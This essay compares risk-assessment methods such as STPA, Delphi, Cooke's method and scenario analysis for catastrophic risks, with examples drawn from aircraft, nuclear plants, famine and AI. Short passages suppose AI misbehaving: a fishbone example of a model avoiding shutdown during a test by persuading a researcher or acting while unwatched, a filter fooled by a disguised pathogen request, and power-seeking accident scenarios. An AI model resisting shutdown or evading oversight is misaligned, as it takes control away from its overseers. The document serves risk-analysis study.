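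The questions can also reveal shared causes. Koessler and Schuett describe an analysis of an aircraft's brakes in which the wheel-speed signals might briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system was working. Two controllers relied on those signals, so both could have the same incorrect information about what the wheels were doing.

Controllers can be people or organisations as well as machines. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, an automatic filter checks the output of an AI company's model, and a team of people can overrule the filter. The filter gives an unsafe command when it approves a disguised request for instructions to make a pathogen, and the team intervenes too late. Koessler and Schuett imagine a researcher who becomes convinced that a model is conscious and gives it internet access to "liberate" it. They think STPA is probably more useful for keeping control of an AI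 system than for giving it the right goals.

STPA is less suited to the parts of a catastrophe that nobody controls. As Koessler and Schuett describe the method, the system under analysis should include only parts that the organisation has some control over. A virus laboratory's analysis would therefore leave out how the virus spreads after it escapes. A government could define a larger system that includes hospitals and border officials, but it would still have no command that stops people from visiting their relatives. STPA also gives no probabilities, so an analyst who finds 200 unsafe commands needs another method to decide which to deal with first.

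The table compares the five techniques.

| Technique | Shared causes | Chains | Feedback loops | Harm without a failure | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mapping | Yes | Yes | Yes | If someone thinks of it | Seldom |
| Cross-impact analysis | In pairs | In pairs | With ratings or a stated order | If someone thinks of it | Usually |
| Bayesian network | Yes | Yes | With time steps | If someone thinks of it | Yes |
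| Copula | Only their statistical effect | No | No | No | Yes |
| STPA | Yes | Yes | Between controllers and what they control | Yes, the questions look for it | No |

### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Some of the most striking claims for STPA come from cases where engineers used it after other methods. In a slide presentation, Kim describes an American missile defence system that had already been through standard hazard analyses. Two people then spent three months on an STPA and found so many flaws that deployment was delayed by six months. The standard analyses had clearly missed a lot, but two people with three more months might also have found flaws using a fault tree, so the case doesn't show how much STPA itself contributed.

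Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared methods more fairly by giving each the same task: listing requirements that would make software safe. They divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each on the software of a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

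| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA did best, but part of its lead over FMEA came from the extra time. Per minute, the students found only about 10% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA. Each method also produced only three results, one from each group. The experiment had no independent list of the real dangers, so it measured how much the students wrote down, which may not reflect how much safer the systems would be.

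In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) studied a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. One analyst found 22 hazards using STPA, and another found 21 using FMEA. Together they found 30 distinct hazards, some of which both analysts identified.

| Found by | Number of distinct hazards |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 |
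| STPA only | 11 |
| FMEA only | 8 |

Only the STPA analyst found that a false collision signal could make the car brake for no reason, and only the FMEA analyst found that an attacker could pose as one of the car's measuring devices. A manufacturer that used only one of the methods would have missed about a quarter to a third of the hazards, although Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods give similar results.

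Their classification also allows a rough test of STPA's main claimed advantage. They classed about five of the hazards as interactions between components. STPA found all of them, and FMEA found three. This small difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily come from the analysts, because only one person used each method and the FMEA analyst had far more industrial experience. The results fit the view that STPA mostly finds different causes of accidents rather than additional ones. Koessler and Schuett report this view as one side of a continuing dispute.

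The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, sponsored a comparison of methods for nuclear plants that are replacing old controls with digital ones. Williams and Clark report in *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees* that no single method could deal with all the hazards. The researchers therefore combined the two with complementary strengths. They used STPA to find unsafe commands, then added those commands to a fault tree.

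They tried this on a small laboratory system in which a pump and a valve keep water in a cooling tank. A traditional fault tree for the tank running dry had seven basic events. The combined tree had 30 and produced 176 combinations of events that would drain the tank.

| What the combination contains | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| Only failures of physical parts | 12 |
| Physical failures and unsafe digital commands | 68 |
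| Only unsafe digital commands | 96 |

More than half of the combinations involve no physical failure. In some of these, all the unsafe commands come from one device, such as a network switch, so an attacker who took over that device could drain the tank. The counts don't measure risk, because the combinations aren't equally likely and Williams and Clark didn't estimate how often the unsafe commands would occur. But they show how many dangerous combinations an engineer could miss by listing only broken pumps and valves.

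### Crises that combine and spread

Beard and colleagues point out that most studies examine one threat at a time, although a global catastrophe tends to combine an event that sets it off, a collapse that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure to respond well enough. These can affect one another. Suppose a serious new disease has a 1% chance of appearing each year and a 10% chance of then spreading worldwide, and the response fails 10% of the time. Multiplying these gives an annual risk of 1 in 10,000. But if a worldwide outbreak fills the hospitals and makes officials ill, the response might fail 80% of the time, and the risk would be 8 in 10,000.

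An analyst can model how one event affects the next when the chain is short. A crisis that spreads for years is much harder to model, because each stage creates new possibilities. A famine might bring down a government, and the fighting that follows might prevent farmers from planting the next crop, which would prolong the famine. A causal map can show this loop, but a Bayesian network needs another copy of every event for each season. Records of earlier famines may also be little help in predicting what will happen in a country that no longer has a government.

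Murray, Barrett and colleagues set a similar limit on their approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They break a risk into a sequence of steps and estimate how often the sequence starts, how likely it is to finish and how much harm it would do. They tested this mainly on cyberattacks, where an attacker has to complete a recognisable series of steps. They don't claim it works for more diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market by AI.

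## How should a technique combine the views of different people?

No one person knows enough to supply every probability in a Bayesian network or a cross-impact table for a famine or a pandemic. An assessor might consult several people to pool their knowledge, cancel out their individual errors, or represent those who would bear the harm. A technique can do one of these well and fail at another.

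### Pooling knowledge, cancelling errors and representing people

Specialists who hold different evidence have to tell each other what they found, because averaging their estimates doesn't combine the evidence. Suppose three specialists agree that about 1 in 1,000 newly found animal viruses could cause a pandemic. Each then runs a different test on the same virus. They find that it infects human cells, that it spreads through the air, and that almost nobody has antibodies against it. Each result is 10 times as likely for a virus that could cause a pandemic as for one that couldn't. Working alone, each specialist raises the estimate to about 1 in 100, so any average of their estimates is also about 1 in 100. But the three results together multiply the odds by 1,000, which makes the chance about 50% if the results are otherwise unrelated.

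Averaging works better when people have the same information and differ only in their mistakes. If 25 engineers estimate the strength of a dam, and their errors are independent and similar in size, the average will typically be off by a fifth as much as one engineer's estimate.

People who live below a dam should be heard on how much risk they should bear, and a technique shouldn't treat their answer as an error to be averaged out. Koessler and Schuett ask for a variety of viewpoints, but their examples are all experts or employees, so a company could meet their criterion without asking anyone it might harm.

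### The Delphi technique

In the Delphi technique, an organiser questions experts in several rounds without telling them who gave which answer. RAND, an American research institute, developed it for military purposes, and in 1968 ran a large set of experiments on how well it forms group judgements. The usual procedure is:

1. The organiser writes the questions, such as how likely the chemical factory's cooling is to fail when needed.
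2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. A panel can have a handful of experts or more than a hundred.
3. The organiser sends everyone the answers and reasons, without names.
4. The experts revise their answers or keep them.
5. The organiser repeats the last two steps until the experts agree or stop changing their minds, usually after two to four rounds in total.

Suppose four engineers use the fault tree and answer 1 in 90,000. The fifth panellist, a maintenance worker, answers 1 in 1,000 because crews sometimes forget to refill the cooling pipes. The median, or middle answer, is 1 in 90,000. In the second round, the engineers read the worker's reason, check the maintenance log and change their answers to about 1 in 1,000. If the organiser had sent out only the median, the engineers would have had no reason to change their answers, and the worker might have given in.

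Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend Delphi to AI companies for important decisions, such as whether to release a model. OpenAI had already consulted professional forecasters before releasing its GPT-4 model, and they predicted that delaying the release would reduce competitive pressure. However, a Delphi study can take months, and outside experts may need confidential information. Beard and colleagues also want researchers to use Delphi and similar methods more often for existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

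### How accurate is Delphi?

Koessler and Schuett rely on a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright, who found that Delphi usually beats both the average of separate judgements and unstructured discussion, at least for known quantities and short-term forecasts. Delphi was more accurate than the simple average in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with unstructured groups, it was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. This second comparison is much weaker evidence, because a five-to-one result would occur by luck about 1 time in 9. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, adds that few studies have tested Delphi's accuracy and that many leave out the relevant conditions. It is therefore hard to tell which parts of the procedure help.

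There is less evidence about long-term forecasts. Koessler and Schuett found only one study, in which panellists predicted changes in the American mental health profession over 30 years and were right about whether 14 of 18 scenarios would happen. A second study, *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy* (Finley and Parente, 2019), checked 31 scenarios that 50 professionals had assessed in 1987. About 80% of the predictions were right, but the panel too often expected things that didn't happen. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast and found that the forecast had been too optimistic.

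An 80% success rate is encouraging for predictions of ordinary developments in a profession, but it is little evidence of skill at predicting rare disasters. Someone who answered "no" to 1,000 questions about 1-in-1,000 disasters would be correct about 999 times, yet would fail to predict any disaster that happened.

### The IDEA protocol and Cooke's method

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first research a question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. A facilitator then shows them the anonymous answers, and they discuss the evidence and what the question means. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically. The discussion helps the experts pool their knowledge without having to agree.

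The mathematician Roger Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, gives more weight to experts who perform well on a test of seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

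The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least this far from those proportions. An expert whose counts are 1, 10, 8 and 1 scores 0.97. One whose counts are 6, 4, 4 and 6, because the ranges were much too narrow, scores about 1 in 700,000. The analyst multiplies calibration C by informativeness I, which is higher for narrower ranges, to get the weight w:

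w = C × I, or 0 if C is below a chosen threshold

As *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) explains, experts below the threshold drop out altogether.

Performance weighting has a good record on questions of this kind. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, examined 49 studies with 530 experts. They calculated weights from most of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination beat equal weights in 42 of the studies, mainly because it gave narrower ranges.

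Bolger and Rowe argued that 10 seed questions are too few to tell experts apart, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020). To answer a related doubt, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel. The real experts differed from one another far more than the shuffled ones, so some experts are consistently better, even if a short test measures this imprecisely. Related seed questions are another problem, because an expert who gets one wrong will often get the others wrong too. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction.

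| Technique | Pools knowledge | Cancels errors | Represents those at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Yes, if panellists share reasons | Yes | Only if they are on the panel |
| IDEA protocol | Yes, through discussion | Yes | Only if they are on the panel |
| Cooke's method | Only through the final combination | Yes, with more weight on better experts | No |
| Causal mapping | Yes | Little | Only if they help draw the map |
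| Cross-impact analysis | Yes | If several experts estimate each entry | Seldom |

*Delphi* (2011), which reviews the technique's history, predicts that the internet will bring wider participation in community planning. But an organiser who invites residents onto a panel should use a separate question to ask what risk they would accept. Combining their answers with engineers' estimates of how often pumps fail would produce a number that measures neither acceptable risk nor the failure rate.

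### The averaging rule can decide the answer

Suppose three experts put the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The analyst could use the arithmetic mean, which adds the estimates and divides by three, or the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the cube root:

Arithmetic: (1/100 + 1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000) ÷ 3 ≈ 1 in 300

Geometric: (1/100 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000,000)^(1/3) = 1 in 10,000

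If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the first answer means about 34,000 expected deaths a year and the second means 1,000. A change in one expert's position also affects each rule's result differently.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100; 1 in 10,000; 1 in a million | 1 in 300 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Highest rises to 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 10,000 |
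| Lowest falls to 1 in a billion | 1 in 300 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

An expert who answers zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else thinks.

The right rule depends on why the experts disagree. If one of them has the correct theory and nobody knows which, the arithmetic mean follows from the rules of probability, just like the sum over the cases where a safety argument is sound or flawed. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three experts have roughly the right theory but make errors that are as likely to multiply the true risk by 100 as to divide it by 100. Experts often disagree about the theory when an event has no precedent, which favours the arithmetic mean. In the example, 99% of that mean comes from the expert who said 1 in 100, so the panel should spend most of its time examining that expert's reasons.

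Cooke objects to averaging in a different case, where experts estimate a quantity such as a number of deaths. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but the true number was 200. When the analysts combined the experts' whole probability distributions and took the middle of the combined distribution, they came close to 200.

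Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges can be even worse. If one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. Combining the distributions keeps both possibilities. For a single yes-or-no event, combining the experts' distributions with equal weights is the same as taking the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, which gives 1 in 300 in the earlier example.

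Occasional huge errors are the main danger in averaging best guesses. Across the 49 studies in *Expert forecasting*, the average of the experts' middle estimates missed by about 1,470 times the true value, mostly because of a few enormous misses. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) compares this with 3.8 times when the experts' probability distributions are weighted equally and 2.2 times when they are weighted by performance. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* (Lobo and Yao, 2025) tested the common assumption that errors follow a bell curve, using 73 data sets with more than 169,000 estimates. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) concludes that adding experts makes an average of best guesses worse but improves the calibration of a panel that gives probabilities.

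### Track records for events without precedent

Weighting experts by performance requires outcomes to check their forecasts against, and there are very few for rare events. Suppose one expert gives each of 50 possible disasters a 1 in 100 chance this year, another gives each a 1 in 10,000 chance, and none happens. If the disasters are independent, the first expert's forecasts implied about a 61% chance of no disasters, and the second's implied 99.5%. The result therefore favours the second expert by less than 2 to 1. If there were still no disasters, it would take about 300 such forecasts to favour the second expert by 20 to 1, and about 30,000 to favour an estimate of 1 in a million over 1 in 10,000 by the same ratio.

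An analyst can weight experts by their answers to seed questions about more common events, but skill on those questions may not transfer to rare catastrophes. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5 to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. An expert may therefore deserve extra weight on some questions but not others.

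*Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters earn rewards for predicting one another's judgements. The organiser can score these predictions immediately, which matters for extinction risks because no one could be rewarded after the event. However, forecasters can score well even if the whole group is wrong about the risk.

AI forecasters also have too few outcomes to be tested against. At a conference session described in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said AI may soon match or surpass the best human forecasters. This would help with questions that resolve quickly, but a good record on elections wouldn't show whether the same system can tell a 1 in 10,000 risk from a 1 in a million risk.

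### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same questions and organisers score the answers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on nuclear weapons, pandemics, AI or other threats, and the others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives their median estimates for the period to 2100, with a catastrophe defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

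| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one threat tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook as well as knowledge of each subject.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute compared them with the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters had underestimated it more.

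| What happened in AI | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and their predictions were less accurate there. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

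The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, which is good evidence that averaging cancels errors. Yet it was no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Extending the trend works well on such questions, but it will miss every catastrophe that breaks with the past.

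The institute found no correlation between short-term accuracy and estimates of existential risk, so these results don't show whether 1% or 6% is closer to the truth. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress support the view that powerful systems will arrive sooner, but they don't support any particular estimate of how likely such systems are to cause a disaster.

Participants also predicted one another's answers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of superforecasters who predicted best put the risk of extinction at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors understood their opponents' arguments better, which would be a reason to trust the lower estimates. But people often assume that others think as they do. Someone who thinks the risk is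 32% would then overestimate everyone else's answer and score badly, whatever the true risk is.

### Asking for very small probabilities

The wording of a question can change the answer more than any averaging rule does. A reader of the institute's announcement noticed that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when a survey asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when it asked for percentages. The odds question also included examples of very unlikely events, which may explain part of the gap. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the effect was probably smaller for experts and superforecasters. Even a 100-fold effect would reduce the experts' estimate from 6% to 0.06%.

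*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people may read 1 in 700 as a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. It recommends using a common denominator and more than one format. An organiser could therefore ask how many times in a million an event would happen, show the expert the same answer as a percentage, and ask whether both look right. This would catch slips, but it wouldn't show which format gives the more accurate answer.

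Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". In 2025, the institute was still working on methods to improve these forecasts.

### Errors that a whole panel shares

Averaging can't remove an error that everyone makes. Cooke points out that scientists on a panel have similar training, read the same literature and often know each other. In 40 panels, he found that where the true answers fell within one expert's distributions correlated with where they fell within another's, at 0.39 on average. If errors had that correlation and no extreme outliers, averaging the estimates of 10 experts would reduce the typical error to 67% of one expert's, and averaging 100 would reduce it only to 63%. If errors were independent, the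 figures would be 32% and 10%.

Recruitment can make the problem worse. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where extinction risk is a prominent concern, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in such risks. Superforecasters could share the opposite bias, since they built their records on questions where predicting the status quo is often correct.

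An organiser can recruit from more distant fields and check whether people learned something independently or read the same paper. Agreement among the experts is a poor sign that these steps have worked. Cooke found that agreement was associated with better calibration in panels that were already accurate, and with worse calibration in the others.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used language models as Delphi panellists and praised the results as reproducible, since the researcher can set how much the answers vary. But copies of one model share the same training data, so the panel can make the same mistake every time.

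### Too much agreement, or too little

Critics have long suspected that Delphi creates agreement by showing people what the majority thinks. Because answers are anonymous, a junior engineer doesn't know which one came from a famous professor, but she still learns if nine of ten panellists disagree with her. The organiser can reduce the pressure to conform by sending out panellists' reasons before their numbers, and by ending the study when answers stop changing, whether or not the panel agrees. The IDEA protocol goes further and treats the remaining disagreement as part of the result.

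The tournament had the opposite problem. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although participants could earn money for persuasive arguments. Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their own views, more so on long-term questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Some participants gave more practical explanations, saying that they had communicated through written comments, waited a week or more for replies, and hardly knew their teammates.

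Smaller teams and live conversation might therefore help. The institute has also tried adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find questions whose answers would change their minds. If they still disagree, the analyst should report both positions, because averaging them can produce an estimate that nobody believes. For example, if half a panel says 1 in 10 and the other half 1 in 10,000, the geometric mean is about 1 in 300.

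### Warnings from a minority

A median can discard a correct warning completely. In the factory example, the median would have stayed at 1 in 90,000 even if the maintenance worker had said the cooling was certain to fail. A median could also have discarded the warnings of the engineers who opposed launching *Challenger*.

The arithmetic mean preserves a lone panellist's warning whether or not it is well founded. If 99 panellists consider an event practically impossible and one says 10%, the mean is about 0.1%. University of York's *Forecasting and the wisdom of crowds* describes a more selective rule, the skew-adjusted extremized mean, which uses the pattern of forecasts to identify small groups that seem especially well informed. This rule still uses only the forecasts themselves, so it can't distinguish a well-informed dissenter from a crank who gives the same number.

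The organiser should therefore report any estimate far from the rest, along with the reasons for it. Before the panel's answer reaches a decision-maker, the organiser should also have someone check those reasons, which at the factory meant looking in the maintenance log.

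## What does it mean for a technique to make the future clearer?

Koessler and Schuett gave priority to techniques that "provide clarity on future developments", and they credit scenario analysis, causal mapping, Delphi and cross-impact analysis with a focus on the future. But clarity could mean at least four things. Suppose the country that depends on imported grain wants a clearer view of the next 20 years. Its government might want to:

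- predict whether a famine will happen
- consider a wider range of futures than it does now
- know which early signs to watch for
- find a decision that works tolerably well whatever happens

A technique can do one of these and fail at the others. A list of ten ways a famine could start widens the range of futures people consider without predicting anything. A forecaster might correctly put the risk of famine at 2% a year without helping the government know which signs to watch.

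### Scenario analysis

In scenario analysis, a group describes several ways events could unfold and asks what each would mean. The most common version builds four scenarios from two uncertainties. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, divide it into eight stages, which the grain importer could follow like this:

1. Choose the issue, such as the food supply over the next 20 years.
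2. List the driving forces, meaning the events and trends that could affect it, such as drought, fuel prices and export policy.
3. Group related forces and draw arrows between them, so that each group leads to one outcome, such as the size of harvests abroad.
4. Describe two extreme but plausible versions of each outcome.
5. Rank the groups by uncertainty and impact, and keep the top two.
6. Combine their outcomes in a two-by-two matrix.
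7. Add details to each square.
8. Write a story that explains how each future comes about.

| | Steady harvests abroad | Erratic harvests abroad |
|---|---|---|
| **Exporters keep trading** | Cheap grain | Unstable prices |
| **Exporters restrict trade** | Expensive grain | Shortage |

To write the shortage story, the group works out a sequence of events, perhaps with an event tree. A drought ruins a harvest, a large exporter bans sales, its neighbours copy the ban, merchants hoard what is left, and the government cannot find a seller. The group then discusses what risks each story creates. Koessler and Schuett say AI companies could do the same with driving forces such as regulation and US-China relations. They also suggest starting from emergencies, such as a leaked model, much as governments write worst-case scenarios for their national risk registers.

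A matrix is easy to discuss because it leaves out most of the possible combinations of outcomes. Ten driving forces with two outcomes each can combine in 1,024 ways, and the matrix distinguishes only four. Koessler and Schuett point out that the technique gives no guidance on choosing the forces, so the result depends heavily on who takes part; crop disease, for example, won't appear in any of the stories if nobody mentions it.

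### Fishbone diagrams

A group can write four scenarios that all leave out the harm it needs to assess, such as mass starvation. A fishbone diagram avoids this by starting with the harm and reasoning backwards to its causes. The group writes the harm as the head of a fish, draws a spine, and adds a bone for each category of cause, such as equipment, people, methods and surroundings. Within each category, they keep asking "why?" until the answers stop being useful. In an aviation example from Koessler and Schuett, the head is a failed tyre. One cause under equipment is mismatched tyres, and one reason for the mismatch is that someone replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

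For an AI company, the head might be a model that avoids being shut down during a test. The group would ask whether the model could persuade a researcher to leave it running, and whether it is ever left unwatched, such as during a change of shift.

The diagram is similar to a fault tree but simpler, with no gates or probabilities. It takes little time, but it can't show feedback loops, and a group that forgets a category will probably miss every cause in it. It helps a group find causes it hadn't considered, some of which may be worth watching for, but it doesn't predict anything.

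### Classifications of risks

A classification can help a group notice what it has overlooked. Koessler and Schuett distinguish typologies, which come from abstract concepts, from taxonomies, which come from data. Virologists, for example, classify viruses by their genome, their structure and how they replicate. Nobody has data on AI catastrophes, so Koessler and Schuett recommend typologies for the catastrophes themselves and taxonomies for their causes.

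One way to find gaps is to sort scenarios in a table by two characteristics and look for empty cells. Researchers at Google DeepMind sorted published accounts of AI accidents by technical cause (a badly specified goal, a wrong goal learned in training, or both) and by path to catastrophe (a single kind of system seeking power, or several systems interacting). They found accounts for all three causes on the first path, but for only one on the second. The two empty cells may represent accidents that nobody had thought of or accidents that can't happen, and someone has to try writing an account of each to find out.

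Koessler and Schuett give another example. Avin and colleagues classified global catastrophes by the critical system affected, how the damage spreads and why prevention fails, but mentioned AI only as a weapon. Recombining their categories suggests a different danger, in which food supplies come to depend entirely on AI systems, people trust those systems too much to check them, and the food supply breaks down.

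A typology can reveal gaps only along the dimensions its makers chose. Koessler and Schuett therefore recommend keeping at least two typologies, although each takes a lot of work. Google DeepMind's taxonomy of risks from language models, for example, had 23 authors.

### How detail misleads

IEC 31010 cautions, as Koessler and Schuett report, that there is little evidence that scenarios developed in this way actually occur. This is a good reason not to treat them as predictions, and it is also what one would expect, because every added step makes a story less likely. The grain shortage has five steps. If each has a 70% chance of following from the ones before, the chance of the whole story is:

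0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 17%

Every step is more likely than not, but the story as a whole probably won't happen.

But added detail can make a story seem more likely. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability of an event in the following year, and others estimated that of the same event together with a possible cause. The researchers also tested 245 students. The table gives the geometric mean of each group's estimates.

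| Group | Event alone | Event with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and relations are suspended: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% |

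Relations could break down without an invasion of Poland, so the longer description can't be more probable than the shorter one. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely a break would be if there were an invasion. The answer is fairly high, and it raises people's estimate of both events happening.

The forecasters who saw only the short description may instead have forgotten about Poland, as people forgot the car battery in the fault-tree experiment. Their estimate would then be too low, and the longer description would have reminded the others of a real danger. The experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. But the same kind of expert rated a less probable event more than three times as likely, so how persuasive a story is tells us little about how likely it is. *Burdensome Details*, an essay on this experiment, warns that futurists may get people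 to believe long, detailed histories of the future in the same way. It adds that people who catch the mistake when they see two descriptions side by side may still make it elsewhere.

Tversky and Kahneman describe a second bias that matters more for catastrophes. Thinking in scenarios biases people toward outcomes that follow from a few likely steps and against outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose a food supply could fail in 20 independent ways, each with a 3% chance over 20 years. A group might dismiss each one as far-fetched, but the chance that at least one happens in that time is 46%.

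They still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and for establishing that an outcome is possible.

### Do scenario exercises change people's judgement?

Few researchers have tested whether a technique makes the future clearer. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) cite a count of 23 ways to create scenarios and note that experiments on them are extremely rare.

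Two early experiments with students reached opposite conclusions about how scenarios affect confidence in forecasts. In 1993, Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less sure of their forecasts. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology students became more confident in their 50-year forecasts of quantities such as the world's population. Only the second experiment had a control group. Schoemaker's explanation was that vivid stories make extreme outcomes seem more likely, a bias that counteracts overconfidence. Derbyshire and colleagues report that neither they nor a team led by Phadnis could reproduce his result.

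*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) studied people who were helping American transport agencies plan for the next 30 years. In two workshops, 55% and 69% of the experts' judgements changed after they worked with several scenarios, but their overall confidence did not. In the second workshop, average confidence was 81.1% before and 81.4% after.

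The experts' opinions did change in a pattern after they studied a single scenario. When they changed their minds about an investment that suited the scenario, 63% of the changes were favourable, while 69% were unfavourable when the investment was wasteful in that scenario. Since the organisers had assigned the scenarios at random, an expert's opinion of a new rail line could depend on which scenario they happened to receive. Part of the pattern comes from the method, because the experts' votes determined which investments suited each scenario. But the pattern fits a warning from Wright, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Scenario Planning and Foresight*, that such tools can narrow managers' expectations as well as challenge them.

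In a third workshop, the share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12% to 23%. These workshops had no control group either, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect.

The 2025 experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues had better controls and tested the fourth stage, where people describe two extreme but plausible outcomes. The researchers asked 264 graduates for a high and a low figure for future British house prices and for monthly COVID-19 deaths in England, and varied one word in the question.

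| Word used | Average gap between high and low house prices | Average gap between high and low monthly deaths |
|---|---|---|
| "Probable" | £76,000 | 5,100 |
| "Plausible" | £91,000 | 7,400 |
| "Surprising" | £193,000 | 25,000 |

In this experiment, the word "surprising" more than doubled the gap, while "plausible" made little difference. Advocates of scenarios often say that asking what is plausible frees people from thinking about what is probable, and this result doesn't support them. A few enormous answers account for much of the difference in deaths, and the participants were members of an online panel working alone. The experiment also measured the width of the ranges, which people can easily increase by guessing wildly. Even so, a group studying catastrophes has good reason to try replacing the word, since doing so takes no extra effort.

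### Early warning signs

People can also use scenarios to decide what to watch for. If events keep matching one scenario, the government can treat this as a warning. Koessler and Schuett mention a causal map that Cremer and Whittlestone used in 2021 to look for signs of transformative AI. Memory was one of the abilities that seemed likely to make many others possible, so progress on it would be a sign.

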